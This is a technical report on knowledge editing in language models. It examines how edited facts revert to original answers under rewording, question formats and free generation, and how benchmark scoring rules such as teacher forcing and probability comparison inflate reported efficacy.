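# Reversion of edited facts under paraphrase, question format and sampling

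## What a knowledge edit changes and what it means for a fact to revert

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answer to one factual query without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its knowledge about the world is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of that knowledge was wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Retraining a large model to fix one fact is too expensive, so researchers have built editors, which change a small share of the weights or attach a small module to the network.

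An edited model usually outputs the new answer when someone prompts it with the exact wording used for the edit. It does so less reliably when they reword the prompt, turn it into a question or a multiple-choice item, or sample the answer at random. In those cases, the model sometimes outputs the old answer.

Editors treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, use the unfinished sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The subject is Danielle Darrieux, the relation is "mother language", and an unedited model supplies the object, "French". The edit should make it "English" instead. So the sentence is the edit prompt, "French" is the original answer and "English" is the new one. (French is also the true answer. The example comes from a benchmark of deliberately false edits.)

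A triple contains no wording, but the editor has to compute its change from particular words, often a single sentence. Even word order can matter. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) note in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that their edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits.

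### How the editors work

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the new answer. Constrained versions limit the damage by changing only one layer of the network, and Meng and colleagues' version also keeps every weight within a tiny distance of its starting value. The training objective also matters. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares two variants that train the same layer. FT-L uses the prediction at the last prompt token to raise the probability of all the answer's tokens at once. FT-M applies the ordinary training loss to the answer and masks out the prompt. On Llama2-7b-chat, with counterfactual facts from Wikidata, FT-L reached 45% edit success and FT-M 100%. However, "edit success" here pools the original wording with paraphrases, so these figures don't show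 how results differ between them.

MEND, described in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), edits a model using a set of small helper networks. Fine-tuning on one example produces a gradient, a matrix that gives the direction in which each weight should move. The helpers learn from a training set of edits to turn this gradient into a more targeted change, which MEND applies in one step. The gradient matrix is far too big to process directly, but for a single example it is the product of two vectors, so the helpers process those vectors instead. Training the helpers takes hours or days, after which an edit takes about a tenth of a second.

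Locate-then-edit methods first find where in the network to intervene. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the hidden state (the vector that the model carries for each token). Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, scrambled the subject so that the model tended to lose the fact, and then restored hidden states one at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. Apart from the states just before the output, the strongest effects came from middle layers at the last token of the subject, which in the running example is the end of "Darrieux".

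Their editor, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in a middle feed-forward layer as a lookup table, with a key vector going in and a value vector coming out. The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the end of "Darrieux". ROME then searches for a value $v_*$ which, put in place of the layer's output at that position, makes the model complete the edit prompt with "English". The search changes no weights, and it carries a penalty for disturbing what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a". Last comes a least-squares problem. If $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values that the layer already stores, ROME picks the new matrix $\hat W$ that solves

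$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

The edit should map the Darrieux key to the value that yields "English" while disturbing everything else as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution that takes little compute, $\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$, where $C = KK^T$ summarises the existing keys (approximated using a sample of Wikipedia text) and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap $v_* - Wk_*$.

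MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends this to thousands of facts. It drops the hard constraint and minimises a sum of squared errors over old and new associations together, so the new mapping is only approximate, even for the edit prompt. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that MEMIT drops the constraint because thousands of exact constraints would probably conflict or badly damage the model. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in GPT-J.

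*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the least-squares idea and adds a projection, which restricts the weight change to directions that have almost no effect on the keys of the knowledge to be preserved. It estimates those keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, it scored 98.9% on the edit prompts of the CounterFact benchmark and 94.2% on paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. The projection helps a great deal when edits accumulate, but it protects other facts, and the objective still has no term for other wordings of the edited fact.

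The last family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a memory. GRACE, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, keeps a codebook of edits and replaces the hidden state with a stored value when a query matches an entry. WISE likewise keeps new knowledge in extra parameters. With a codebook, the edit affects a reworded query only if that query matches the stored entry. If the match fails, the original network runs unchanged, and we should expect the original answer.

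### Why other wordings are an empirical question

It is tempting to read $\hat W k_* = v_*$ as a guarantee that the fact has changed. It guarantees something only for one key. Multiply ROME's edited matrix by any other key $k$ and the result is

$$\hat W k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

At $k_*$, the fraction $\alpha$ is 1, so the edit applies the full shift. For a key from another sentence, $\alpha$ could be 0.9 or 0.3, and the optimisation does not determine its value.

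Rewording can interfere with the edit in two places. These models read left to right, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" depends only on the text up to that point, and new words before the name change the key. If the new words come after the name, the key stays the same, but the later layers have to produce "English" from a value that ROME tuned on a different continuation. Meng and colleagues computed both vectors over a set of random prefixes to make the edit more robust across contexts. The prefixes help modestly, since leaving them out of the key lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

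An edited model can also give the new answer where it doesn't fit. Liu and colleagues gave edited models the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and still got the new answer, "English". All nine editors they tried failed such negated prompts on all four datasets. They conclude that the edit may tie the name to the new answer largely regardless of the surrounding words. If they are right, an edit can do well on paraphrases simply because the model produces "English" after almost any mention of Darrieux, which is enough to pass most rewordings of this query. Either way, researchers cannot predict the outcome from the equations and have to test the edited model on reworded queries.

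### The two standard benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of test edits. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, has 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to edit into the model. They chose false facts because earlier benchmarks often tested answers the model was already likely to give, which makes editing look easier than it is.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) prints the full Darrieux record. The edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", with "English" as the new answer and "French" as the true one. The record also includes two paraphrase prompts, one of which ends "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" after an unrelated sentence about a Nashville album. Ten neighborhood prompts cover other people whose language should stay French, such as Léon Blum and Montesquieu. The record also has some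 openings for longer text, such as "Danielle Darrieux was born in".

These are cloze prompts, unfinished statements for the model to complete. A few records instead combine a question with the start of its answer, such as "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is", which *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reproduces. Even there, the model continues a sentence and does not have to begin the answer itself.

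zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) uses real questions, and its new answers are true. A sample record in the ROME paper asks "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and wants "1958". It supplies one rephrased question, "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", and one unrelated question, about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, whose answer should not change. The rephrasing is clumsy, and a reader might fairly wonder whether a commissioning and a launch are the same event.

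Both benchmarks yield the two numbers that nearly every editing paper reports. Efficacy is the success rate on the edit prompt itself, which some papers call reliability. Generalization is the success rate on paraphrases of it. CounterFact counts a success when the new answer is more probable than the true one, while zsRE asks whether the new answer is the model's top prediction. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues got these results, in per cent:

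| Editor | GPT-2 XL, efficacy | GPT-2 XL, generalization | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 97.4 | 53.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |

The three editors have nearly the same efficacy, but their generalization differs by up to fifty points, so efficacy alone is almost no evidence that a fact changed. An editor with high generalization can also change the model's answers about other subjects. When Meng and colleagues trained MEND on CounterFact's own edits, its generalization on GPT-2 XL rose from 65.4% to 97.0%, but its success rate on neighborhood prompts fell from 37.9% to 5.5% because the model now favoured the new answer for nearly all the subjects in those prompts.

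### Reversion and other failures

An edited fact has reverted when the model gives the original answer to a query that should now get the new one. This happens if, for example, the edited Darrieux model answers a reworded query with "French". If it answers "German", or "English" followed by a run of the same word, the edit has failed in some other way.

Meng and colleagues print samples that show the difference on a single edit. They changed the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a Sega video game, to Microsoft, then prompted the edited models with openings about the game. After constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that "Sega's newly formed Sonic Team" was overseeing development, which is a reversion. In another sample, the same edited model named Microsoft as the seller. They report that Sega still appeared about half the time with this method. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME once produced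 "a new studio called Playdead", which is neither the original answer nor the new one. The edit still had some effect, because the text goes on to give the studio a boss from Microsoft. After unconstrained fine-tuning, GPT-J named the right company but then repeated "Microsoft Studios" over and over.

These failures probably have different causes. A reversion suggests that whatever produced the original answer is still in the network and that the new wording bypassed the edit. Endless repetition looks more like damage from the edit itself. Reversion is the most serious failure for someone who edits a model to remove a wrong or private answer, because it brings back the text they wanted gone. A generalization score doesn't measure how often this happens, since it counts only whether the new answer succeeded.

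To identify a reversion, a tester needs to know the model's answer before the edit. The zsRE record has no field for it. CounterFact lists the true answer, which is often a good substitute, but the "No edit" row of the table shows that in 22.2% of cases the unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. In those cases, the true answer would not be the model's original answer. It is safer to run the queries on the unedited model first and record its answers.

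Added passages, argument and long dialogue can also bring back a model's original answers, but this report covers only changes in wording, question format and decoding (how the model picks each token of its answer).

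## Deciding what counts as success and what counts as reversion

A benchmark's true answer to a question about a fact matches the model's original answer only if the model answered correctly before the edit. A tester who relies on benchmark labels can therefore count reversions only for such facts.

### Filtering for known facts

Park, Kim and Jo (2025) apply this filter to CounterFact in *SUIT*, which presents a locate-then-edit method that builds its key and value vectors only from the directions most relevant to the edit. They keep a record only if the unedited model generates the true answer, to measure changes to facts the model had rather than the insertion of facts it lacked. On the filtered records, the unedited LLaMA3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 all score 0.0% for efficacy and generalization, so any success after the edit comes from the edit.

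For LLaMA3, the same filter leaves only 144 of zsRE's 19,086 records if the model must also give the labelled answers to the neighborhood prompts. Much of the problem is that models often answer zsRE's questions in sentences. LLaMA3's first token, for example, was "the" 4,902 times and "he" 388 times. When asked which airport China United Airlines is part of, a model may write a whole sentence naming Beijing Capital International Airport, while the label is "Beijing Nanyuan Airport".

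That sentence would still serve as a record of the original answer. On zsRE, Park and colleagues use the model's earlier responses to check that unrelated answers survive the edit. A tester can use the model's earlier response about the edited fact in the same way.

The filter should also check the unedited model's answer to each reworded query separately, because a model may complete the edit prompt correctly but fail on a paraphrase of it even before the edit. If it fails on that paraphrase again after the edit, the failure isn't a return to the true answer.

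### The scoring rules

Here $x$ is the query, $a$ is the original answer, and $a^*$ is the new answer, with tokens $a^*_1,\dots,a^*_T$. All probabilities $p$ come from the edited model.

CounterFact's own rule compares the two answers. The edit succeeds if

$$p(a^* \mid x) > p(a \mid x),$$

where the probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The log-likelihood margin, $\log p(a^* \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x)$, expresses the same comparison as a single number, which is positive for a success. The rule needs no generated text, but it ignores every answer except these two. An edit passes with "English" at 2% and "French" at 1%, even though the model would nearly always write something else.

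zsRE's rule is token accuracy under teacher forcing:

$$\text{TokenAcc} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[a^*_t = \arg\max_v\, p(v \mid x, a^*_{<t})\right].$$

At each position, the scorer supplies the correct preceding tokens, $a^*_{<t}$, and checks whether the model's top choice is the next correct token. Suppose an edit should make "Horacio Coppola" the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, but the edited model's first choice is "Walter". The scorer records a miss and then supplies "Horacio", after which the model easily predicts "Coppola". If each name is one token, the edit scores one half, even though the model's own answer under greedy decoding would start with "Walter".

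Free generation takes this help away. The model writes $y_1, y_2, \dots$ from its own earlier tokens, and exact match requires

$$y_1 y_2 \cdots y_T = a^*.$$

In the SUIT paper, Park and colleagues check this without generating anything. They use the teacher-forced test but require every token to match. The result is the same as generating the answer with greedy decoding. If $a^*_1$ is the top choice, the model writes it and then predicts the second token from the same prefix the scorer would have supplied, and so on to the end of the answer. Both checks stop at token $T$ and ignore anything the model would write after it. A stricter version requires the output to end there.

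A judge model is a second language model that reads the question, the expected answer and the output $y$, then returns a verdict:

$$J(x, a^*, y) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

A judge can accept a correct answer inside a full sentence or in a different word order, which exact match can't. The judge's instructions determine which answers are rejected.

String matching searches the first $n$ tokens of the output for the new answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, add a second condition. (Haewon Park is the first author of both this paper, which introduces an editor called CoRE, and the SUIT paper.) They generate up to 50 tokens and count a success only if

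$$a^* \text{ appears in } y_{1:50} \quad \text{and} \quad a \text{ does not.}$$

They argue for this strict rule because a probability comparison doesn't guarantee that the model will write the new answer. It also misses outputs that start with the new answer and later return to the original. Editing methods can pass the rule on the edit prompt. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT scores 90.9% on CounterFact, while MEND and IKE (which puts the edited fact into the prompt) score only 0–1%.

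The choice of rule affects the score even of an unedited model. The SUIT paper (Park et al.) reports that unedited LLaMA3 scores 35.9% on zsRE under token accuracy. The CoRE paper (Park et al.) reports 2.7% for unedited Llama3 under the strict rule. A good part of a token-accuracy score can thus come from tokens that the model would have got right without the edit.

### One output under every rule

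The Darrieux edit replaces French with English. In an invented example, the edited model decodes greedily and completes the edit prompt with "English, although she grew up speaking French." Each language name is a single token in this example.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than original | Success | "English" was the top first token, so it beat "French" |
| Token accuracy under teacher forcing | 1.0 | The only token of the answer matches |
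| Exact match, cut to the answer's length | Success | The output starts with "English" |
| Exact match on the whole output | Failure | The output continues |
| String match for the new answer | Success | "English" appears |
| Judge model | Probably failure | The second half contradicts the first |
| CoRE's strict rule | Failure | "French" appears |

A change of punctuation can alter the result. If the output were "English. She grew up speaking French", an evaluation that stops generation at the first full stop would pass only "English" to the judge, which would accept it. If generation continued past that point, the strict rule would still reject the output.

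The strict rule also produces false alarms. It rejects "English, not French", which is a good answer, and "English. She starred in many French films", where the original answer appears as an ordinary adjective. Subtracting a strict score from 100 therefore does not give a reversion rate.

### How far realistic scoring lowers efficacy

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how these choices affect published results. They tested six editors (FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. MEND is incompatible with Llama-3-8b, which leaves 17 pairs of editor and model. In the main experiments, they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so damage from earlier edits could not build up.

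The study used 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact and built a third benchmark, QAEdit, from three existing question collections: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. QAEdit has 19,249 questions, including the one about Grete Stern's husband. The study scored each model only on the QAEdit questions it had answered wrongly before the edit, which left 10,213 to 12,715 questions per model.

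They then scored the same edits in two ways. "Editing evaluation" is the usual practice in editing papers, while "realistic evaluation" follows the way researchers normally test question answering. The two differ in four modules:

| Module | Editing evaluation | Realistic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | The question after the instruction "Please answer the question" |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation, greedy |
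| End of the output | The length of the expected answer | A full stop, a line break or the model's end-of-text marker |
| Metric | Share of tokens that match | Verdict of a judge model, GPT-4o-mini |

Average efficacy on QAEdit fell from 0.956 under editing evaluation to 0.389 under realistic evaluation. It also fell from 0.965 to 0.557 on CounterFact and from 0.956 to 0.438 on zsRE. Scores on paraphrases dropped as well.

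GRACE and WISE, the two editors that add a memory, account for much of the drop. Without them, the average scores under realistic evaluation are about 0.56 on QAEdit and 0.78 on CounterFact. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8b, GRACE scored very slightly higher than ROME under editing evaluation, but its efficacy fell from 1.000 to 0.008 under realistic evaluation, while ROME kept an efficacy of 0.877.

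### Which change does the damage

To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues changed the modules one at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. They did this first with the question alone, then with the instruction in front of it. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. They introduced the judge before changing the length because a token match can't compare texts of different lengths.

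| Scoring | ROME, question alone | ROME, with instruction | GRACE, question alone | GRACE, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, cut to answer length, token match | 0.985 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.412 |
| Free generation replaces teacher forcing | 0.967 | 0.851 | 0.996 | 0.036 |
| Judge replaces token match | 0.954 | 0.783 | 0.992 | 0.003 |
| Output runs to its natural end | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.301 | 0.000 |

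Adding the task instruction changes the input very little, since the wording of the question stays the same. It lowers ROME's score by under six points and GRACE's by almost sixty. Such instructions usually help an unedited Llama-3-8b, so the extra words are unlikely to be confusing in themselves. GRACE's stored entry apparently fails to match once the prompt around the question changes.

Teacher forcing inflates scores by different amounts in different conditions. With the question alone, switching to free generation lowers ROME's score by two points. With the instruction added, the switch lowers ROME's score by eight points and GRACE's from 0.412 to 0.036. An unedited model can get a third of zsRE's tokens right, so little of GRACE's 0.412 may have come from the edit. Replacing the token match with a judge lowers scores slightly more, because the judge doesn't give partial credit for an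 incomplete name.

For ROME, the largest loss comes from letting the model keep generating after it has answered. With the question alone, ROME's efficacy falls from 0.954 to 0.478, and FT-M's falls from 1.000 to 0.202. These outputs start with the right answer and go wrong afterwards. One edited model answered the question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then wrote the name twice more. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The instruction helps models stop, which is why ROME scores higher with it (0.556) than without it (0.478).

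Yang and colleagues say that errors after a correct answer are also the main reason GRACE and WISE do so badly in the full comparison. This explanation fits WISE, whose score drops from 0.482 to 0.108 when its output (with the instruction) runs to its natural end, but not GRACE. With the instruction, GRACE's score has already fallen to 0.003 while the output still stops at the length of the expected answer, which leaves no room for trailing errors.

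The table is better evidence for the relative effect of each change than for the exact efficacy of either editor. ROME's final score of 0.556 should be close to its 0.691 on the full QAEdit set for the same model. Random variation in a sample of 3,000 is under two percentage points either way, so some other difference between the runs must explain the gap.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026) also found a teacher-forcing gap in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. They made a long series of edits from MQuAKE, a benchmark for reasoning over edited facts, and tested the model at the end. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 0.912 under teacher forcing and 0.604 in free generation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 0.986 and 0.201. Teacher forcing doesn't always give the higher score. R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, had largely broken the Llama model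 by the end and scored 0.026 under teacher forcing but 0.074 in free generation. A string search over a longer output may have had more chances to find the answer.

### Why these drops are not reversion rates

The fall from 0.956 to 0.389 overstates the share of edits that came undone, because many of the failures are of another kind. The judge's instructions list a correct answer repeated several times as an example to mark incorrect, so writing "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times counts as a failure even though the model wrote only the new answer. That verdict is fair for someone who wants a usable chatbot, but it doesn't show a return to the original answer.

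QAEdit also keeps only questions that the model got wrong before editing, and it doesn't record those wrong answers. An edited model could return to its original mistake, which would count as a reversion here, but a judge given only the correct answer can't tell an old mistake from a new one. CounterFact does list the true answer, but Yang and colleagues used its standard test set without first checking which facts each model had right, and their judge again returned only "correct" or "incorrect".

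Some of the failures are probably reversions. GRACE uses the unedited network whenever its entry doesn't match the query, so its near-zero scores would be almost entirely due to reversion. The published scores don't include the count of reversions that would confirm this.

### String matching and changing ranks

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, asked whether the scoring rule also affects which editor looks best. They compared four: MEMIT, LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices) and two that leave the model alone and put edited facts into the prompt. One of these inserts the whole batch, while the other retrieves the four facts closest to the query. The authors made edits in batches of 16 and tested 2,048 records from each of four benchmarks. On CounterFact with GPT-J, they got these scores:

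| Editor | Token accuracy | New answer more probable | String match in 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts in the prompt | 0.391 | 0.794 | 0.511 |
| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 0.365 | 0.800 | 0.505 |
| LoRA | 0.356 | 0.688 | 0.442 |
| MEMIT | 0.312 | 0.866 | 0.462 |
| No edit | 0.095 | 0.614 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first when the rule compares the probabilities of the new and original answers, third by string match, and last by token accuracy. The paper's text also calls it the worst by string match, but its tables put LoRA lower. MEMIT has the same three placings on GPT-2 XL. Pohl and colleagues conclude that the probability comparison, which the MEMIT paper uses for CounterFact, appears to favour MEMIT. A likely reason is that MEMIT often makes the new answer more probable than the original without making it the model's top choice, which satisfies the probability comparison but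 not the other two rules.

These scores shouldn't be compared with the efficacy figures elsewhere, because they seem to pool all of CounterFact's query types, including questions about other people whose answers should stay the same. That would explain why an unedited GPT-J scores 0.614.

A manual check of string matching also covered 200 records, including 150 chosen as hard cases because at least one editor's output first contained the expected answer in the second half of 64 generated tokens. Raters decided whether the first answer in each output was correct. String matching missed few correct answers once the model had written at least 10 tokens. False positives were a bigger problem, and they increased beyond about 30 tokens.

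In one of their examples, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and his time as prime minister, then said in a new paragraph that he was born in Rome, and the match came from that mention of his birthplace.

In a test for reversion, an accidental match can be miscounted as either success or reversion. A longer output is more likely to mention the new answer by luck, and also more likely to mention the original answer without reverting to it. CoRE's strict rule uses a 50-token window, well into the range where Pohl and colleagues saw false positives increase, though CoRE cuts the window to 10 tokens for a separate test with a chat template.

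A judge model can help if it is good enough, but a weak one can do worse than string matching. At 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the human raters on 88% to 92% of outputs, depending on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed on 90% to 96%, and the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct on 63% to 76%. With 200 records in all, the difference between Qwen and string matching is too small to settle which is better, but the gap between Mistral and string matching is clearer.

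### Counting three outcomes

Each of these rules produces a single success score, and two editors can get nearly the same score for opposite reasons. Yang and colleagues also ran 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another on Llama-3-8b. Under realistic evaluation, ROME ended with an efficacy of 0.001 and GRACE with 0.022. On unrelated questions, the share of answers that stayed the same was 0.000 for ROME and 1.000 for GRACE. ROME had wrecked the model, while GRACE had left it intact and, most likely, still giving its original answers to the edited questions.

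A tester can separate these cases by giving each output one of three labels:

| Label | What the output does | Examples for the Darrieux edit |
|---|---|---|
| New | Gives the new answer and adds no error to it | "English"; "English, not French" |
| Original | Gives the original answer first | "French"; "She spoke French from birth" |
| Neither | Anything else | "German"; "English English English"; "English, although she grew up speaking French" |

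"Neither" is an awkward name for the last example, which contains both answers. It belongs in that group because the model gave the new answer but then contradicted it with the original. These mixed outputs are worth noting separately within the group because the original answer still came back.

If $N$ queries pass the known-fact filter, then

$$N = n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{original}} + n_{\text{neither}}, \qquad \text{reversion rate} = \frac{n_{\text{original}}}{N}.$$

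The success rate is $n_{\text{new}}/N$, and the rest is the rate of other failures. The labels should come from text the model generates freely to a natural stopping point, because only that text matches what a user would see.

Jung and colleagues use a multiple-choice test that comes close to this scheme. Each question offers the pre-edit answer, the post-edit answer, an unrelated answer and an "uncertain" option. Their main results reduce these choices to a single accuracy score, but counting each choice separately would give the reversion rate for that format.

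A judge model can assign the labels if its instructions include both answers and their common variants, such as "UK" for "United Kingdom". Before relying on the judge, the tester should run it on the unedited model's outputs for the same filtered queries. The judge should label all of these outputs "original", and any other label is an error. This check doesn't cover the other two labels, so a person still has to read a sample of the edited model's outputs.

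## What the standard paraphrase sets test, and why their scores run high

A generalization score depends on the benchmark's rewordings as much as on the scoring rule. CounterFact, zsRE and QAEdit have only one or two rewordings per fact, and most are close to the edit prompt.

### Where the rewordings come from

CounterFact takes its wording from ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues' (2021) dataset of hand-written templates for each relation. For the sport that someone plays, a template might be "{} plays the sport of", where the braces stand for a name. For each record, Meng and colleagues drew one of the relation's templates as the edit prompt and two others as the paraphrases, then filled in the subject. The records cover about 34 relations, with an average of 645 per relation. All records for a relation share one list of templates, so the 42,876 paraphrase prompts contain far fewer distinct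 rewordings.

Some paraphrases also begin with unrelated text. *CollabEdit* (2024) prints the original data for the Darrieux edit, in which one paraphrase is "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native". The other is the prompt that opens with the Nashville album. Meng and colleagues don't mention the unrelated text when they describe how they built the set, and the sample record in their paper has none. That record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one of its paraphrases, "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in", barely rewords it.

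zsRE gives one rephrased question per fact. Editing papers generally describe these as products of back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and then back into English. That would explain the odd wording of the Panzer 58 question.

QAEdit also has one rephrasing per question, written by GPT-4. Yang and colleagues told it to keep the meaning and a neutral tone, change the wording, and avoid phrases such as "Could you tell me". They read some of the results and judged them highly effective, but the instruction excludes the chatty phrasing that people often use with a chatbot.

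Here is one record from each set:

| Set and new answer | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, "English" | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native | Unrelated sentence in front; "mother tongue" before the name became "native" after it | Full name; unfinished statement; answer expected next |
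| zsRE, "1958" | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | "Commissioned" became "launch"; the name moved to the end | Full name; "What year"; question; answer expected next |
| QAEdit, "Horacio Coppola" | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | "Married" became "spouse" | Full name; question; answer expected next |

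### Which features make the test easy

All three paraphrases repeat the subject's full name. CounterFact's templates do this automatically because they insert the same string. GPT-4 could have referred to Grete Stern another way, but in this record it didn't. Repeating the name helps ROME in particular, since ROME takes its key from the name's last token. A user might write only "Darrieux", or describe her by one of her films, and these paraphrases don't test whether the edit would still hold in those cases.

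Each prompt also stops where the answer should begin, so the model never has to build a sentence around it. The format stays much the same. CounterFact's random draw can pair a plain statement with one of the few templates that combine a question with the start of its answer, but even then the model only completes a sentence. A high score on any of these sets is therefore weak evidence that an edit holds when the prompt changes from a statement to a question or the reverse.

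Using only a few rewordings per fact weakens the evidence about any single fact, because one or two successes can't show that an edit holds across many wordings. It doesn't by itself raise the average score. If a benchmark drew ten paraphrases per fact from the same pool instead of one, we should expect the same mean over thousands of facts.

Some editors also compute their edits using text similar to the test paraphrases. ROME, for example, uses random prefixes, which disturb the prompt in much the same way as the sentence about Shayna and Yossel. The prefixes cover only part of the paraphrase, because they don't include the change from "mother tongue" to "a native".

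For editors that learn from a training set, the overlap can be larger. Meng and colleagues tested KE (Knowledge Editor), which uses a helper network as MEND does, in its standard form and after training on 10,000 CounterFact records. On GPT-2 XL, the training raised KE's paraphrase score from 75.4% to 95.8% but, as with MEND, sharply lowered its score on neighborhood prompts, from 30.9% to 6.9%, so the higher paraphrase score is poor evidence of a better edit.

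In-context editors can expose the model to the test wording even more directly. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) prints the Darrieux prompt used by IKE, an editor that puts the new fact into the prompt. The prompt gives worked examples about other people before it mentions Darrieux. One states that the mother tongue of Robert Lecourt is English and then continues "Robert Lecourt, a native English". This example shows the model how to complete "Danielle Darrieux, a native".

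CounterFact also contains harder prompts, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including". To continue this one well, the model has to use the new location without naming it. The generalization score excludes these prompts. Instead, Meng and colleagues score the generated text by its word overlap with Wikipedia articles about things that share the new answer. For GPT-2 XL, this score rises from 31.9 without an edit to 41.9 with ROME, but it doesn't measure how often the text reverted to the original location, Ankara.

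The standard sets still identify weak editors. Constrained fine-tuning passes fewer than half of CounterFact's paraphrases, so even these mild rewordings show when an edit is tied closely to one sentence. The sets are much less useful for distinguishing a good edit from a very good one.

### Passing a paraphrase without writing the answer

CounterFact's comparison of two answers is especially lenient on paraphrases. After "Danielle Darrieux, a native", the obvious next word is "of", but an edited model passes if it ranks "English" above "French", even if it would write "of" and then name a town.

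To see how much this matters, we can compare Meng and colleagues' scores for ROME with those in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), a paper on detecting edits. It counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction on a paraphrase. Both papers apply ROME to one fact at a time and use CounterFact:

| Model edited with ROME | New answer more probable than true answer | New answer is the top prediction |
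|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 83.7% |

The papers used different samples of records (the second made 1,000 edits per model), so the gaps of 24 and 15 points are approximate. When the new answer is more probable than the true one but isn't the top prediction, some third continuation is more probable than both. This seems to happen on a sizeable minority of paraphrases, even for an editor with nearly perfect published generalization. Top-prediction counts are lower still for editors built to make many changes at once. On GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 622 of 1,000 facts and MALMEN, another helper-network editor, on 297.

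A broken model can also get about half the prompts right when the test only compares two answers. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, still use this rule to study how little text an editor needs to estimate a layer's existing keys. One of their cut-down editors, making a single edit at a time, scores about 50% on edit prompts, paraphrases and neighborhood prompts. Ranking the two answers at random would give the same score. So a paraphrase score of 50% under this rule doesn't mean that the model gives the new answer for half the rewordings.

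### When the prompt is at fault

"Danielle Darrieux, a native" is a poor prompt for eliciting someone's mother tongue. A perfectly edited model could reasonably continue with "of" or "speaker of English". A strict rule counts either as a failed edit, even though much of the problem is the prompt.

The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this affects CounterFact more than the other sets. They scored the same editors and models on all three benchmarks, and these are the averages under token accuracy with teacher forcing:

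| Set | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.965 | 0.405 | 0.560 |
| zsRE | 0.956 | 0.792 | 0.164 |
| QAEdit | 0.956 | 0.779 | 0.177 |

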